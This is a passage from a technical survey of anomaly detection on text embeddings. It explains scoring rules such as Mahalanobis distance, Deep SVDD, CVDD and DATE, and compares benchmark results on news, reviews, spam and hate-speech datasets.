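Here $w$ sets the direction of the plane, $\rho$ sets its offset, and each $\xi_i$ measures how far normal text $i$ falls on the wrong side. The parameter $\nu$ is an upper limit on the share of the normal set that may fall there, so $\nu = 0.05$ lets the boundary exclude at most 5% of it. The anomaly score is

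$$s_{\mathrm{SVM}}(x) = \rho - w \cdot \phi(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

where $k$ is the kernel and the weights $\alpha_i$ are zero for normal texts well inside the boundary.

Separating texts from the origin makes sense with the kernel that Xiao and Fan used, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 as the distance between texts grows. For a text far from the whole normal set, every term of the sum is close to 0, so the text is on the origin's side of the plane.

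The rule uses one kernel width $\gamma$ for the whole normal set, which could be a problem for the airline, with its tight baggage cluster and scattered complaints. As with the spam filter, the settings are also hard to choose without example anomalies. When Ruff and colleagues used the one-class SVM as a baseline, they tried four values of $\nu$ between 0.05 and 0.5 and reported the best result.

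An isolation forest uses neither distances nor a boundary. It takes a random coordinate of the embeddings, splits the texts at a random value of that coordinate, and repeats this on each part until every text is alone. A text with an extreme value on some coordinate tends to be alone after a few splits. The forest averages the number of splits over many such trees and converts it into a score:

$$s_{\mathrm{IF}}(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)}$$

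Here $\bar{h}(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate the text, and $c(n)$ is the number expected for $n$ texts. For 256 texts, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A text that needs 5 splits on average scores about 0.71, and one that needs 15 scores about 0.36.

This works well when anomalies stand out on a single coordinate, as a card payment of a million dollars would. The coordinates of an embedding seldom have a clear meaning, and a difference in topic may be spread thinly over hundreds of them, so most random splits do little to separate unusual texts from ordinary ones.

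### Taking the shape of the normal set into account

Embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring distance from the mean in units of the normal set's spread in each direction:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the normal set. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

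Take embeddings with only two coordinates, uncorrelated and with a mean of (0, 0), and let the variances be 4 and 0.25. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances differ:

$$D(2,0) = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{4} + 0} = 1 \qquad D(0,2) = \sqrt{0 + \frac{2^2}{0.25}} = 4$$

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary. The second is four standard deviations away, in a direction where normal texts hardly vary. Many papers leave out the square root and would report these distances as 1 and 16, which doesn't change the ranking.

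Mahalanobis distance suits a normal set that forms a single elliptical cloud, as data from a Gaussian distribution do. It can fail badly when the set forms two clouds. Suppose that along one direction half of the airline's messages lie around −3 and the other half around +3, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A message at 0, where almost no normal texts lie, gets a distance of 0, the lowest possible score. A typical message at 3 gets $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95.

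If the normal texts come with class labels, the detector can compute one mean per class and score a text by its distance to the closest mean. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes this version, in which all classes share one covariance matrix. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses the same formula on sentence embeddings.

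A Gaussian mixture needs no class labels. It models the normal set as $K$ elliptical clouds with shares $\pi_k$, and its score is high where the total density is low:

$$s_{\mathrm{GMM}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

A mixture of two clouds gives the airline's typical message at 3 about 45 times the density of the message at 0, so it ranks them correctly. But someone has to choose the number of clouds, $K$, and each cloud with its own covariance matrix needs enough texts to estimate that matrix.

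### Comparing the normal set with a background

Density alone may be the wrong measure of how anomalous a text is. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point whose density is low relative to a reference distribution. They note that using Gaussian mixtures or nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly sets a uniform reference, which treats every position in the space as equally likely beforehand. A uniform reference is an odd choice for text, because ordinary language occupies only a small part of an embedding space, and some features, such as message length, can vary widely without making a message suspicious.

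Ren and colleagues introduced a version of Mahalanobis distance with a more informative reference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a text's squared distance to a background set from its squared distance to the normal set:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the background set. If both sets are Gaussian, this score is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the background density to the normal density, plus a constant.

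The subtraction helps because squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions. If $l_d$ is a text's offset from the mean along direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of normal texts along it, then

$$D^2(x) = \sum_{d} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Suppose an anomaly lies three standard deviations out in one direction and looks ordinary in 4,000 others. The one informative direction adds 9 to the sum. The others together add about 4,000 for any text, with a standard deviation of about 89, so chance variation hides the 9. If the background set has the same mean and spread as the normal set in those 4,000 directions, the subtraction cancels their contribution. It leaves most of the 9 as long as the background varies widely in the informative direction.

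Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a test on small photographs. The out-of-distribution images differed from the normal ones mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions contributed much of the score but did little to separate the two groups. Subtracting the background raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. They also tested the method on CLINC, a text dataset where the task was to recognise requests outside a known set of intents. With embeddings from a BERT model that had no extra training for the task, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. After they trained BERT further on the labelled intents, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.979 and the relative form 0.976. The correction seems to matter most when the embedding model has not been trained further for the task, which is the case for most text detectors.

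Their background set was all the normal data with the class labels removed. This doesn't work when the normal set has only one class, because both distances are then identical and every text scores zero. A one-class detector needs a separate background, such as general web text for a chatbot that should only answer questions about flights. The choice of background, like the choice of normal set, affects which texts the detector flags.

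Steinwart and colleagues proved that a classifier can do the same job. Label the normal texts 1, label samples from the reference distribution −1, and train an ordinary classifier to separate them. If $h(x)$ is the density of normal texts relative to the reference and $\rho$ is the threshold below which a text counts as anomalous, the two groups can be weighted so that

$$P(\text{normal} \mid x) = \frac{h(x)}{h(x) + \rho}$$

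This probability exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$, so an ideal classifier has the same decision boundary as an ideal density estimate thresholded at $\rho$. The classifier needs a source of background examples but no labelled anomalies.

### Reconstruction error and Deep SVDD

An autoencoder is a network of the kind that Manevitz and Yousef trained to compress and rebuild documents, applied here to embeddings. Its anomaly score is the squared difference between the embedding $v$ and the rebuilt version $\hat{v}$:

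$$\hat{v} = \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(v)) \qquad s_{\mathrm{AE}}(v) = \lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert^2$$

Liu and colleagues' method relies on the network rebuilding unfamiliar texts badly, but the network may rebuild them well, because nothing in its training makes it bad at rebuilding anomalies.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, shows how this can go wrong. As a detector, it keeps the main directions, drops the rest and scores a text by how much is lost. In the two-coordinate example above, suppose it keeps only the first coordinate. The point (0, 2) then has an error of 4 and (2, 0) has an error of 0. But (20, 0) also has an error of 0, although it lies ten standard deviations from the mean. PCA can't detect a text that is extreme in a direction where normal texts vary a lot. An autoencoder can bend its compressed space to fit the data,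 but it may miss such texts too.

Because no embedding model is best on every dataset, Liu and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each of several embedding models. They also train the autoencoders so that their compressed versions of the same normal text match. A text gets a higher anomaly score if its compressed versions match poorly, and a separate small network sets the weight of each embedding model for that text.

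Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a sphere around the normal set. According to *Anomaly-Injected Deep Support Vector Data Description for Text Outlier Detection* (2021), it has trouble with complex data unless someone designs good features first. Deep SVDD trains a neural network $\phi_W$ to produce the features, by pulling all normal texts towards a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi_W(x_i) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2 \qquad s_{\mathrm{SVDD}}(x) = \lVert \phi_W(x) - c \rVert^2$$

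The second term of the objective keeps the network's weights $W$ small. The score assumes that the network maps normal texts near the centre $c$ without also mapping anomalies there. But the network can minimise the first term by mapping every input to $c$, so that anomalies also score zero. Ruff and colleagues call this manifold collapse and warn that neural anomaly detectors are prone to it. A milder form can be harder to notice, because the training loss is low even though the network has discarded the features that would have revealed an anomaly.

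### Thousands of dimensions and dozens of texts

Embeddings with thousands of coordinates cause two separate problems. The first is that distances between points become nearly equal. If two random points have independent coordinates with a variance of 1, the distance between them averages about 1.8 with 2 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 4,096 coordinates, it averages about 90.5, but the standard deviation is still only about 1. Among 1,000 other such points, the farthest from a given point would be only about 6% farther away than the nearest, so a rule based on nearest neighbours would depend on tiny differences.

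Real embeddings are less extreme because their coordinates are correlated and texts vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways. This is why nearest-neighbour rules can work on them.

The second problem affects Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian mixtures, which need a covariance matrix. For 4,096 coordinates, this matrix has 8,390,656 separate entries. A sample of $n$ texts varies in at most $n-1$ directions, so 50 texts leave at least 4,047 directions with an estimated variance of exactly zero. The formula divides by these variances, so the distance is undefined. Pan used 20 normal prompts, which cover at most 19 directions.

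Collecting more texts than dimensions makes the calculation possible but not accurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the normal set has 8,192 texts, twice the number of dimensions. The estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Dividing by 0.09 makes a harmless deviation's contribution to the squared distance more than ten times too large. The estimates also fit the texts they were computed from, so a new normal text gets, on average, about twice the squared distance of a text in the set. A threshold based on the normal set's own scores would therefore flag almost every new text, so setting the threshold requires fresh normal texts.

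Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance, still has this problem because it requires estimating two covariance matrices. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the method becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$ with a much simpler one:

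$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\Sigma} + \alpha\, \bar{\lambda} I$$

Here $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average variance over all directions and $I$ is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. If the average variance is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a direction that the sample missed gets a variance of 0.1 instead of 0, so the distance can be computed again. With $\alpha = 1$, Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance on a different scale. With only a few dozen texts, shrinkage has to be strong, which discards much of the information about shape that made Mahalanobis distance attractive. A cruder alternative ignores correlations and estimates only the 4,096 variances.

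Projection, usually with PCA, reduces the number of dimensions before scoring. Li and colleagues tested it by cutting OpenAI embeddings from 3,072 dimensions to 768. They scored the reduced embeddings with LOF and with LUNAR, a neural network that builds on nearest-neighbour methods.

| Rule and dataset | AUROC, 3,072 dimensions | AUROC, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| LUNAR, AG News | 0.907 | 0.890 |
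| LOF, AG News | 0.896 | 0.798 |
| LUNAR, film reviews | 0.664 | 0.681 |
| LOF, film reviews | 0.652 | 0.624 |

LUNAR lost little or gained slightly, while LOF lost a tenth of a point on AG News. So a projection that is nearly harmless for one rule can remove much of what another depends on. The projection also made scoring slower, though computing the embedding took most of the time.

Choosing which directions to drop is hard without example anomalies, because directions with little variance can be noise in one dataset and reveal anomalies in another. In the photographs that Ren and colleagues tested, these directions were mostly noise, so dropping them would have helped. PCA used as a detector relies on them, on the assumption that anomalies show up where normal texts hardly vary. Some researchers avoid the choice by replacing activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, only a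 few of which are active at once.

Rescaling every vector to length 1 is a simpler fix for another violation of the Gaussian assumption. Müller and Hein (2025, *Mahalanobis++*) found that the vectors inside image models vary strongly in length, and that rescaling them consistently improved detection with Mahalanobis distance across 44 models. Their evidence comes from images, but both findings are easy to check on a language model's activations. Some text embedding models already return vectors of length 1.

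### Attention heads and context vectors

All of these rules start from one vector per text, so they can't recover what pooling has lost. Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), the method that Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns several ways of pooling a text instead of one. It starts with a fixed vector $h_i$ for each word, usually from GloVe or a similar method. A small network with $r$ attention heads then assigns weights to the words. Head $k$ gives word $i$ the weight $a_{ik}$, the weights of each head add up to 1, and the head's summary of the text is the weighted average

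$$m_k = \sum_{i} a_{ik}\, h_i$$

Each head has a partner, a context vector $c_k$, which stands for one theme of the normal set. CVDD measures the distance between summary and theme by the angle between them:

$$d(c_k, m_k) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{c_k \cdot m_k}{\lVert c_k \rVert\, \lVert m_k \rVert}\right)$$

This is 0 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Training adjusts the heads and the context vectors together so that these distances are small on normal texts. A penalty $\lambda \lVert C^{\top}C - I \rVert^2$, where the columns of $C$ are the context vectors, pushes the themes apart so that the heads don't all learn the same one. The anomaly score of a new text is the average distance over all heads:

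$$s_{\mathrm{CVDD}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} d(c_k, m_k)$$

The two-token example by Hofmann and colleagues, in which normal and anomalous texts have the same average, shows what this can add. Suppose a CVDD head has learned to give more weight to tokens near (1, 1), which only the normal texts contain, and its context vector points the same way. The summary of a normal text then points towards (1, 1), so the distance is 0. An anomalous text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Any weighted average of the two is at right angles to (1, 1) or is zero, so the distance is about 0.5.

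The themes CVDD learned from film reviews were easy to interpret. One head gave the most weight to "great" and "excellent", another to "awful" and "stupid", and a third to "plot" and "story". The review with the highest anomaly score repeated the same phrase many times.

CVDD is also less likely to collapse than Deep SVDD. Its word vectors are fixed and each summary must be an average of the vectors for the text's own words, so the network can't easily map every text to the same point. It could still do so if all normal texts shared a word. For example, if every normal email ended with the same legal notice, a head might attend only to that notice.

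Ruff and colleagues compared CVDD with a one-class SVM on plain averages of the same word vectors. The table shows AUROC for five of their tests, each named after the class of news articles or newsgroup posts treated as normal. The third column uses the score above with three heads. The last column uses only the theme that performed best when they checked it against the test labels.

| Normal class | One-class SVM on averages | CVDD, mean of 3 themes | CVDD, best single theme |
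|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Foreign exchange | 0.886 | 0.825 | 0.997 |
| Computers | 0.820 | 0.709 | 0.866 |
| Recreation | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.689 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.618 | 0.751 | 0.838 |

The mean over themes did worse than the plain average on three of these five classes. A single theme did better than the plain average on four of the five, so the heads often picked up a useful signal that the final averaging weakened. Some themes consisted of general words such as "get", "know" and "way", which fit almost any text. A user could read the word lists and drop such themes by hand, as Ruff and colleagues suggest, but the last column gives the scores for a user who picks the best theme.

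CVDD also ignores word order when it uses GloVe word vectors. Each word's weight depends only on its own vector and those of the other words in the text, so shuffling the words does not change the score.

### Replaced words and mask patterns

The detector in *DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) uses word order and context directly. It takes the text itself as input and needs no embeddings from another model. It learns by altering normal texts and predicting where the changes are.

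During training, DATE takes a normal text such as "bank hikes prices before election" and picks one of $K$ fixed mask patterns, for instance one that covers the third and fifth words. It replaces the covered words, which might give "bank hikes fees before referendum". From the altered text, a network called the discriminator learns to predict whether each word is original or a replacement, and which mask pattern was used. On AG News, Manolache and colleagues used 50 patterns that each covered half the words.

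To do this well, the discriminator has to learn which words belong together in normal texts. A new text then goes through it undamaged, and the anomaly score reflects how unsure the discriminator is that the words are original. For a text of $T$ tokens, it can be written as

$$s_{\mathrm{DATE}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(\text{token } i \text{ is original} \mid x)$$

For example, after training on sports news, DATE flagged the political words in a report about a jailed Hong Kong democrat because its discriminator scored them as likely to have been inserted.

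The damaged texts serve as the background examples that Steinwart and colleagues describe. DATE makes them from the normal set, so it needs no second collection. Manolache and colleagues also trained the network from scratch, because a pretrained model would already contain information about the anomalies. Detectors built on embeddings instead depend on what the embedding model learned from other texts.

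Training on the word-level task alone works almost as well as training on both tasks. On AG News, the average AUROC was 0.894 with the word-level task alone, 0.859 with the mask pattern task alone and 0.900 with both. The mask pattern task may help more by stabilizing training. With only the word-level task, AUROC could peak early and then fall steeply, while with both it rose or stayed level. A user without labelled anomalies can't see such a peak, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

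DATE scores each token, which preserves information that a pooled vector loses and lets an operator see which words caused an alarm. But the final score is an average, so a few odd words raise it less in a longer message. If 18 words of a 20-word message each have a 95% probability of being original and the other two have 10%, the score is 0.135, compared with 0.05 if all 20 had 95%. In a 200-word message with the same two odd words, the score is only about 0.06.

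DATE may also learn more about vocabulary than about meaning. Manolache and colleagues first let a small language model choose plausible replacements, but words drawn at random from the vocabulary worked slightly better. A random word is often easy to spot because it doesn't fit the topic. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text*, a 2024 thesis that presents DATE, also reports that detectors trained on one author's texts can pick out texts by other writers, so they respond to habits of style too.

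Li and colleagues compared the anomalies in two datasets and similarly concluded that DATE suits spam text messages, which are short and full of phone numbers, odd formatting and urgent phrases. They found that rules applied to embeddings worked better on AG News, where the anomalies are ordinary sentences about a different subject.

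## What benchmarks of embedding-based detection show

The scoring rules are based on different assumptions about where anomalies lie, and only tests on real text can show which assumption is right. Several groups have compared many rules on the same texts, but their results depend heavily on what they counted as an anomaly.

### How a classification dataset becomes a benchmark

Few large text datasets have their real anomalies labeled, so researchers usually take a classification dataset, treat one class as anomalous and discard most of that class to make it rare. For example, Li and colleagues treated world news as the anomalous class in AG News, and it makes up 3.85% of the resulting dataset.

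They built seven other datasets the same way. The anomalies are entertainment stories in BBC News, food articles in N24 News (a collection from the New York Times), texts expressing fear in a collection sorted by emotion, negative film reviews, negative Yelp reviews of businesses, and spam in a collection of emails and another of text messages.

Xiao and Fan report results on twelve datasets in their benchmark, revised in August 2026. One dataset consists of emails from the energy company Enron. Emails from the two busiest accounts count as normal, and emails from accounts with a single message count as anomalous. A detector can do well on this dataset by recognising two people's style and line of work. The anomalies in the benchmark also aren't always rare. In one of the film review test sets, negative reviews count as anomalous and make up 62.5% of the reviews.

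Such a benchmark measures how well a detector separates one human-defined category from the others without seeing any examples of it. This is useful, but a high score doesn't mean the detector can find harmful text. Only two of Li and colleagues' eight datasets, both spam collections, and one of Xiao and Fan's twelve have anomalies that somebody would clearly want to block.

The labels can also cause a reasonable decision to be counted as an error. Both of the AG News anomalies that Li and colleagues print are about stock markets. One is the report on U.S. stocks, and the other says that Indian shares are poised for long-term gains. Business is one of the three normal categories, so it is reasonable for a detector to classify these items as normal, yet the benchmark counts them as misses. If a tenth of the anomalies were indistinguishable from normal items, even the best possible detector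 would reach an AUROC of only about 0.95, because it could only guess on that tenth.

The opposite error is also possible. A report on an obscure sport may be the strangest item in the collection, but sport is a normal category, so flagging the report counts as a false alarm.

### Embeddings and word-level detection on the same texts

Li and colleagues compared 19 methods on all eight datasets. Sixteen apply one of eight scoring rules to embeddings from BERT or OpenAI. The other three, including CVDD and DATE, take the text itself as input. The table gives the AUROC of DATE and of LUNAR, the neural network that builds on nearest-neighbour methods.

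| Dataset | Anomalies | LUNAR, BERT | LUNAR, OpenAI | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | World news | 0.769 | 0.923 | 0.812 |
| BBC News | Entertainment | 0.926 | 0.973 | 0.903 |
| N24 News | Food | 0.628 | 0.832 | 0.749 |
| Emotion | Fear | 0.519 | 0.933 | 0.629 |
| Yelp | Negative reviews | 0.652 | 0.945 | 0.609 |
| Film reviews | Negative reviews | 0.469 | 0.647 | 0.519 |
| Email spam | Spam | 0.842 | 0.934 | 0.970 |
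| SMS spam | Spam | 0.695 | 0.719 | 0.940 |

LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings was the best of the 19 methods on the first five datasets. ECOD was the best on film reviews, but it reached only 0.737. It scores a text by how extreme its embedding is on each coordinate separately. Positive and negative reviews are about the same actors and plots, so their embeddings overlap.

Some of the reported numbers for both Emotion and Yelp must be wrong, so the results for these datasets need some caution. On Emotion, Li and colleagues list ECOD with an AUROC of 0.621 and an AUPRC of 0.744. But anomalies make up about 10% of that test set, and at that share, a method with an AUROC of 0.621 can have an AUPRC of at most about 0.65. The Yelp figures contain a similar contradiction.

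DATE did best on both spam datasets. One spam message tells the reader to call 08715203694 about "un redeemed" points, and a detector that scores each token can pick out such unusual strings. The topic is less unusual, since asking someone to call a number is fairly ordinary in a text message.

Li and colleagues link DATE's advantage to short texts and to lexical burstiness, a measure of how prominent the 20 tokens most typical of the anomalies are. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. The Emotion texts are as short as the text messages, at about 20 tokens on average, and have higher burstiness (0.087 compared with 0.063), yet DATE did badly on them. The emails average 238 tokens and have a burstiness of 0.024, yet DATE did best. The type of token may matter more, because words that express fear are normal English, while long strings of digits and misspelled offers look wrong in any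 text.

DATE's advantage on spam also depends on which methods it is compared with. Xiao and Fan used the same collection of text messages and trained on about as many legitimate ones, roughly 3,000. In their tests DATE reached 0.729, while a plain nearest-neighbour rule reached 0.946 with the best of 33 embeddings. Averaged over ten scoring rules, OpenAI's largest embedding model scored 0.654 on these messages, and a version of Llama 2 trained to produce embeddings scored 0.914. So embeddings can capture what makes spam unusual, although the OpenAI model used in both benchmarks did so rather poorly.

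### When spam looks more normal than ordinary messages

Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.349 on SMS spam with OpenAI embeddings, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A random spam message gets a higher anomaly score than a random legitimate message only about 35% of the time. The scores do separate the two groups, but legitimate messages tend to get the higher ones.

Reversing every score would turn 0.349 into 0.651, but a user without labelled spam could not know to reverse them. The same detector with the same embeddings reached 0.656 on film reviews, where reversing the scores would have lowered the result to 0.344.

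Six of the 19 methods in Li and colleagues' benchmark scored below 0.5 on SMS spam. With OpenAI embeddings, isolation forests scored 0.375, ECOD scored 0.432, and Deep SVDD also scored below 0.5. These three methods flag texts that are far from the centre or have extreme values. LOF and LUNAR, which compare a text with its neighbours, scored 0.786 and 0.719. This pattern would make sense if spam lay near the middle of the normal set, in a gap between ordinary messages. Friends write about many topics and use varied slang, so many of their messages may be further from the average than an advertisement is.

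The reversal can be even worse when the normal set contains anomalies. In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on data that included the anomalies, at a rate of about 3 to 5%. Their SMS collection has 4,825 legitimate messages and 144 spam. With OpenAI's largest embedding model, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 0.170, meaning it ranked a spam message as more normal than a legitimate one 83% of the time.

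The likely cause is that spam messages resemble one another. Cao and colleagues found that spam forms compact clusters in the embedding space, and 144 messages are enough to give each one several close neighbours. The nearest-neighbour rule was among the most robust in their tests overall, but it fails when the anomalies are this alike. ECOD, which doesn't use neighbours, scored 0.642 on the same embeddings, higher than the 0.432 it scored in Li and colleagues' benchmark with the same embedding model. Li and colleagues removed web addresses and special characters from the texts, while Cao and colleagues kept them, which may explain part of the difference.

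### Offensive text among ordinary posts

Cao and colleagues chose spam, fake news, hate speech and offensive language as their anomalies, so their benchmark is more informative about harmful text than the others. The following table shows the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour rule with two OpenAI embedding models.

| Dataset | Anomalies in the dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 146 | 0.892 | 0.829 |
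| False news about COVID-19 | 53 | 0.940 | 0.954 |
| False political claims | 62 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Hate speech | 124 | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| Offensive posts | 21 | 0.559 | 0.550 |

Many combinations of embedding model and detector caught email spam easily. One spam email offers prescription drugs under badly misspelled names, and its embedding lies at the edge of the collection. MiniLM, a small embedding model, did about as well on these emails as the large models.

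The figures for false news are surprisingly high, given that embeddings don't record whether a statement is true. Cao and colleagues suggest that the false items about COVID-19 differ from the true ones in tone, phrasing or structure. If so, the detector picked up a style that was associated with falsehood in this collection.

Detectors rarely scored above 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language. One post in the collection, which calls everyone in the #metoo movement racist, lies among the normal posts in the embedding space. Its words are common in political arguments online, and Cao and colleagues point out that its meaning depends on who wrote it and in what conversation.

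An AUROC of 0.642 is far too low for a usable filter. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 13% of hate speech at a 5% false positive rate. Under the same assumption, the AUROC of 0.923 that LUNAR reached on AG News would mean catching about 64% of the world news at that false positive rate.

The offensive posts are also too few to support firm conclusions. With 21 anomalies and 620 normal posts, an AUROC of 0.559 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is compatible with guessing. Repeating each experiment five times, as Cao and colleagues did, doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same 21 offensive posts.

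In *AD-NLP*, Bejan, Manolache and Popescu (2023) compared different kinds of anomaly and, according to Cao and colleagues, found that anomalies of meaning and style are easier to detect than those that depend only partly on the text. Hate speech is often of the harder kind, because recognizing it can depend on the speaker's identity or the preceding messages. A detector that receives only the post lacks this information, however good its embedding is.

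### Embedding model or scoring rule

Xiao and Fan tested ten scoring rules with each of 33 embeddings on each of twelve datasets. They conclude that the quality of the embedding largely determines how well detection works, and that deep neural detectors have no advantage over simpler rules. Their AUROC figures, averaged over the datasets, support the conclusion about deep detectors better than the one about embeddings.

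| Scoring rule | Average over all embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| One-class SVM | 0.747 | 0.897 |
| Autoencoder | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| LOF | 0.783 | 0.882 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.701 | 0.850 |
| Isolation forest | 0.680 | 0.805 |
| ECOD | 0.631 | 0.810 |

An autoencoder, a neural network, has the highest average score over all embeddings, but it is only about a hundredth ahead of nearest neighbours and slightly worse with the best embeddings. Deep SVDD is clearly worse than either. The extra training doesn't seem to help much once a language model has already arranged the texts by meaning.

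The choice of embedding and the choice of rule affect scores by similar amounts. Averaged over datasets and rules, embeddings score from 0.607 to 0.808, a range of 20 points. Averaged over datasets and embeddings, rules score from 0.631 to 0.789, a range of 16 points. The embedding matters much more only if one excludes ECOD and isolation forests, which narrows the range for rules to 9 points.

A large language model can produce a poor embedding. The weakest of the 33 embeddings comes from the last token of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without contrastive training. It scores 0.607, while the much older GloVe word vectors average 0.661. The same Llama 2 model reaches 0.808 with supervised contrastive training and 0.798 when trained without labelled pairs, so most of the gain doesn't require labels.

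Results also depend on how the token vectors are pooled into one embedding. Using the last token's vector worked better than averaging the vectors of all tokens in most of Xiao and Fan's comparisons, though averaging did slightly better for Llama 3 with supervised contrastive training. Giving some tokens more weight in the average made little difference.

Most users cannot get the results in the last column of the table, because Xiao and Fan used the test labels to find the best embedding for each dataset. For nearest neighbours, choosing the embedding this way gives a score 13 points higher than the average embedding does. Liu and colleagues tried to get some of that benefit without labels, using a multi-view method that combines several embedding models and weights them for each text. Choosing the embedding with test labels helps less on sentiment, where the best nearest-neighbour result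 on one of the film review datasets was 0.734.

### Predicting untested combinations

Evaluating 330 detectors on a dataset takes time. Xiao and Fan found that the scores follow a simple pattern which makes it possible to test only some of them. For each dataset, they put the AUROC values in a table $P$ with one row per embedding and one column per scoring rule. This table is close to low-rank, which means that a few numbers per row and per column are enough to reproduce it approximately. With one number for each, the approximation is

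$$P_{ij} \approx u_i v_j$$

where $u_i$ reflects the quality of embedding $i$ and $v_j$ that of rule $j$. Suppose that one embedding scores 0.90 with nearest neighbours and 0.80 with LOF. If a second embedding scores 0.72 with nearest neighbours, the formula predicts $0.72 \times 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.64$ with LOF.

To test this, Xiao and Fan hid half of each table and predicted the hidden values from the rest. The average error ranged from 2.5% to 7.0% of the true value, depending on the dataset. With 70% of the values hidden, it ranged from 5.4% to 15.3%. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the prediction took 1.88 seconds, compared with about 85 minutes for the full evaluation.

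Someone with a new embedding model could therefore test it with a few rules and estimate its scores with the rest. The estimates are accurate enough to rule out poor combinations but hardly accurate enough to find the best one. At a true AUROC of 0.80, a 7% error is 0.056, larger than the gap between nearest neighbours and LOF in either column of the table above.

Some of the low-rank structure is automatic, because AUROC values are all positive and often similar in size. A table in which every value is 0.8, for example, has rank one. The prediction error was smallest on a film review dataset where most detectors scored close to 0.5, which made their scores easy to predict. It was largest on SMS spam, where results vary most and a good prediction would be most useful.

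The method saves computing time but does not reduce the need for labels. Each known value in the table requires labelled anomalies, and the known half comes from the same dataset as the hidden half. Xiao and Fan's test therefore gives no evidence that a user could predict how detectors will rank on a mailbox with no labelled spam.

### Asking a language model whether a text is anomalous

A language model can also judge a text directly, without an embedding or a scoring rule. In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) tested this on five of Li and colleagues' datasets with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. They prompted each model for a short explanation followed by an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

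One version of the prompt named the normal categories and defined an anomaly as any text that belongs to none of them. The other version also named the anomalous category. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4o with each prompt and of the best detector trained on normal texts.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, normal categories named | GPT-4o, anomalous category also named | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
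| AG News | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.923 |
| BBC News | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.973 |
| Film reviews | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.737 |
| N24 News | 0.767 | 0.990 | 0.832 |
| SMS spam | 0.794 | 0.986 | 0.940 |

When the prompt named only the normal categories, GPT-4o outperformed the trained detectors on two of the five datasets and DeepSeek-V3 on one, although Yang and colleagues write that both models "consistently outperform" them. When the prompt also named the anomalous category, GPT-4o outperformed the detectors on all five datasets and DeepSeek-V3 on four, but the task was then ordinary classification, because the model only had to decide which of the listed labels fit best.

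Even the first version of the prompt specifies which shared property makes the texts normal, information that a one-class detector doesn't get. A detector trained on 17,417 positive film reviews may treat a text as anomalous because it differs from them in sentiment, but also because it differs in language, source website or length. The word "positive" in the prompt removes this ambiguity, which probably explains much of GPT-4o's lead on film reviews. The reviews are also public, and GPT-4o may have been trained on them and their labels.

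The names of normal categories help less when they are vague. In N24 News, food is the anomalous category, and the 23 normal categories include "Style", "Travel" and "Well". A food article could fit several of these, and the prompt instructed the model to treat a text as normal if it fit any of them. Naming food as the anomalous category in the prompt raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.990. Without naming food, adding longer descriptions of the normal categories, written by GPT-4o, raised it from 0.767 to 0.879.

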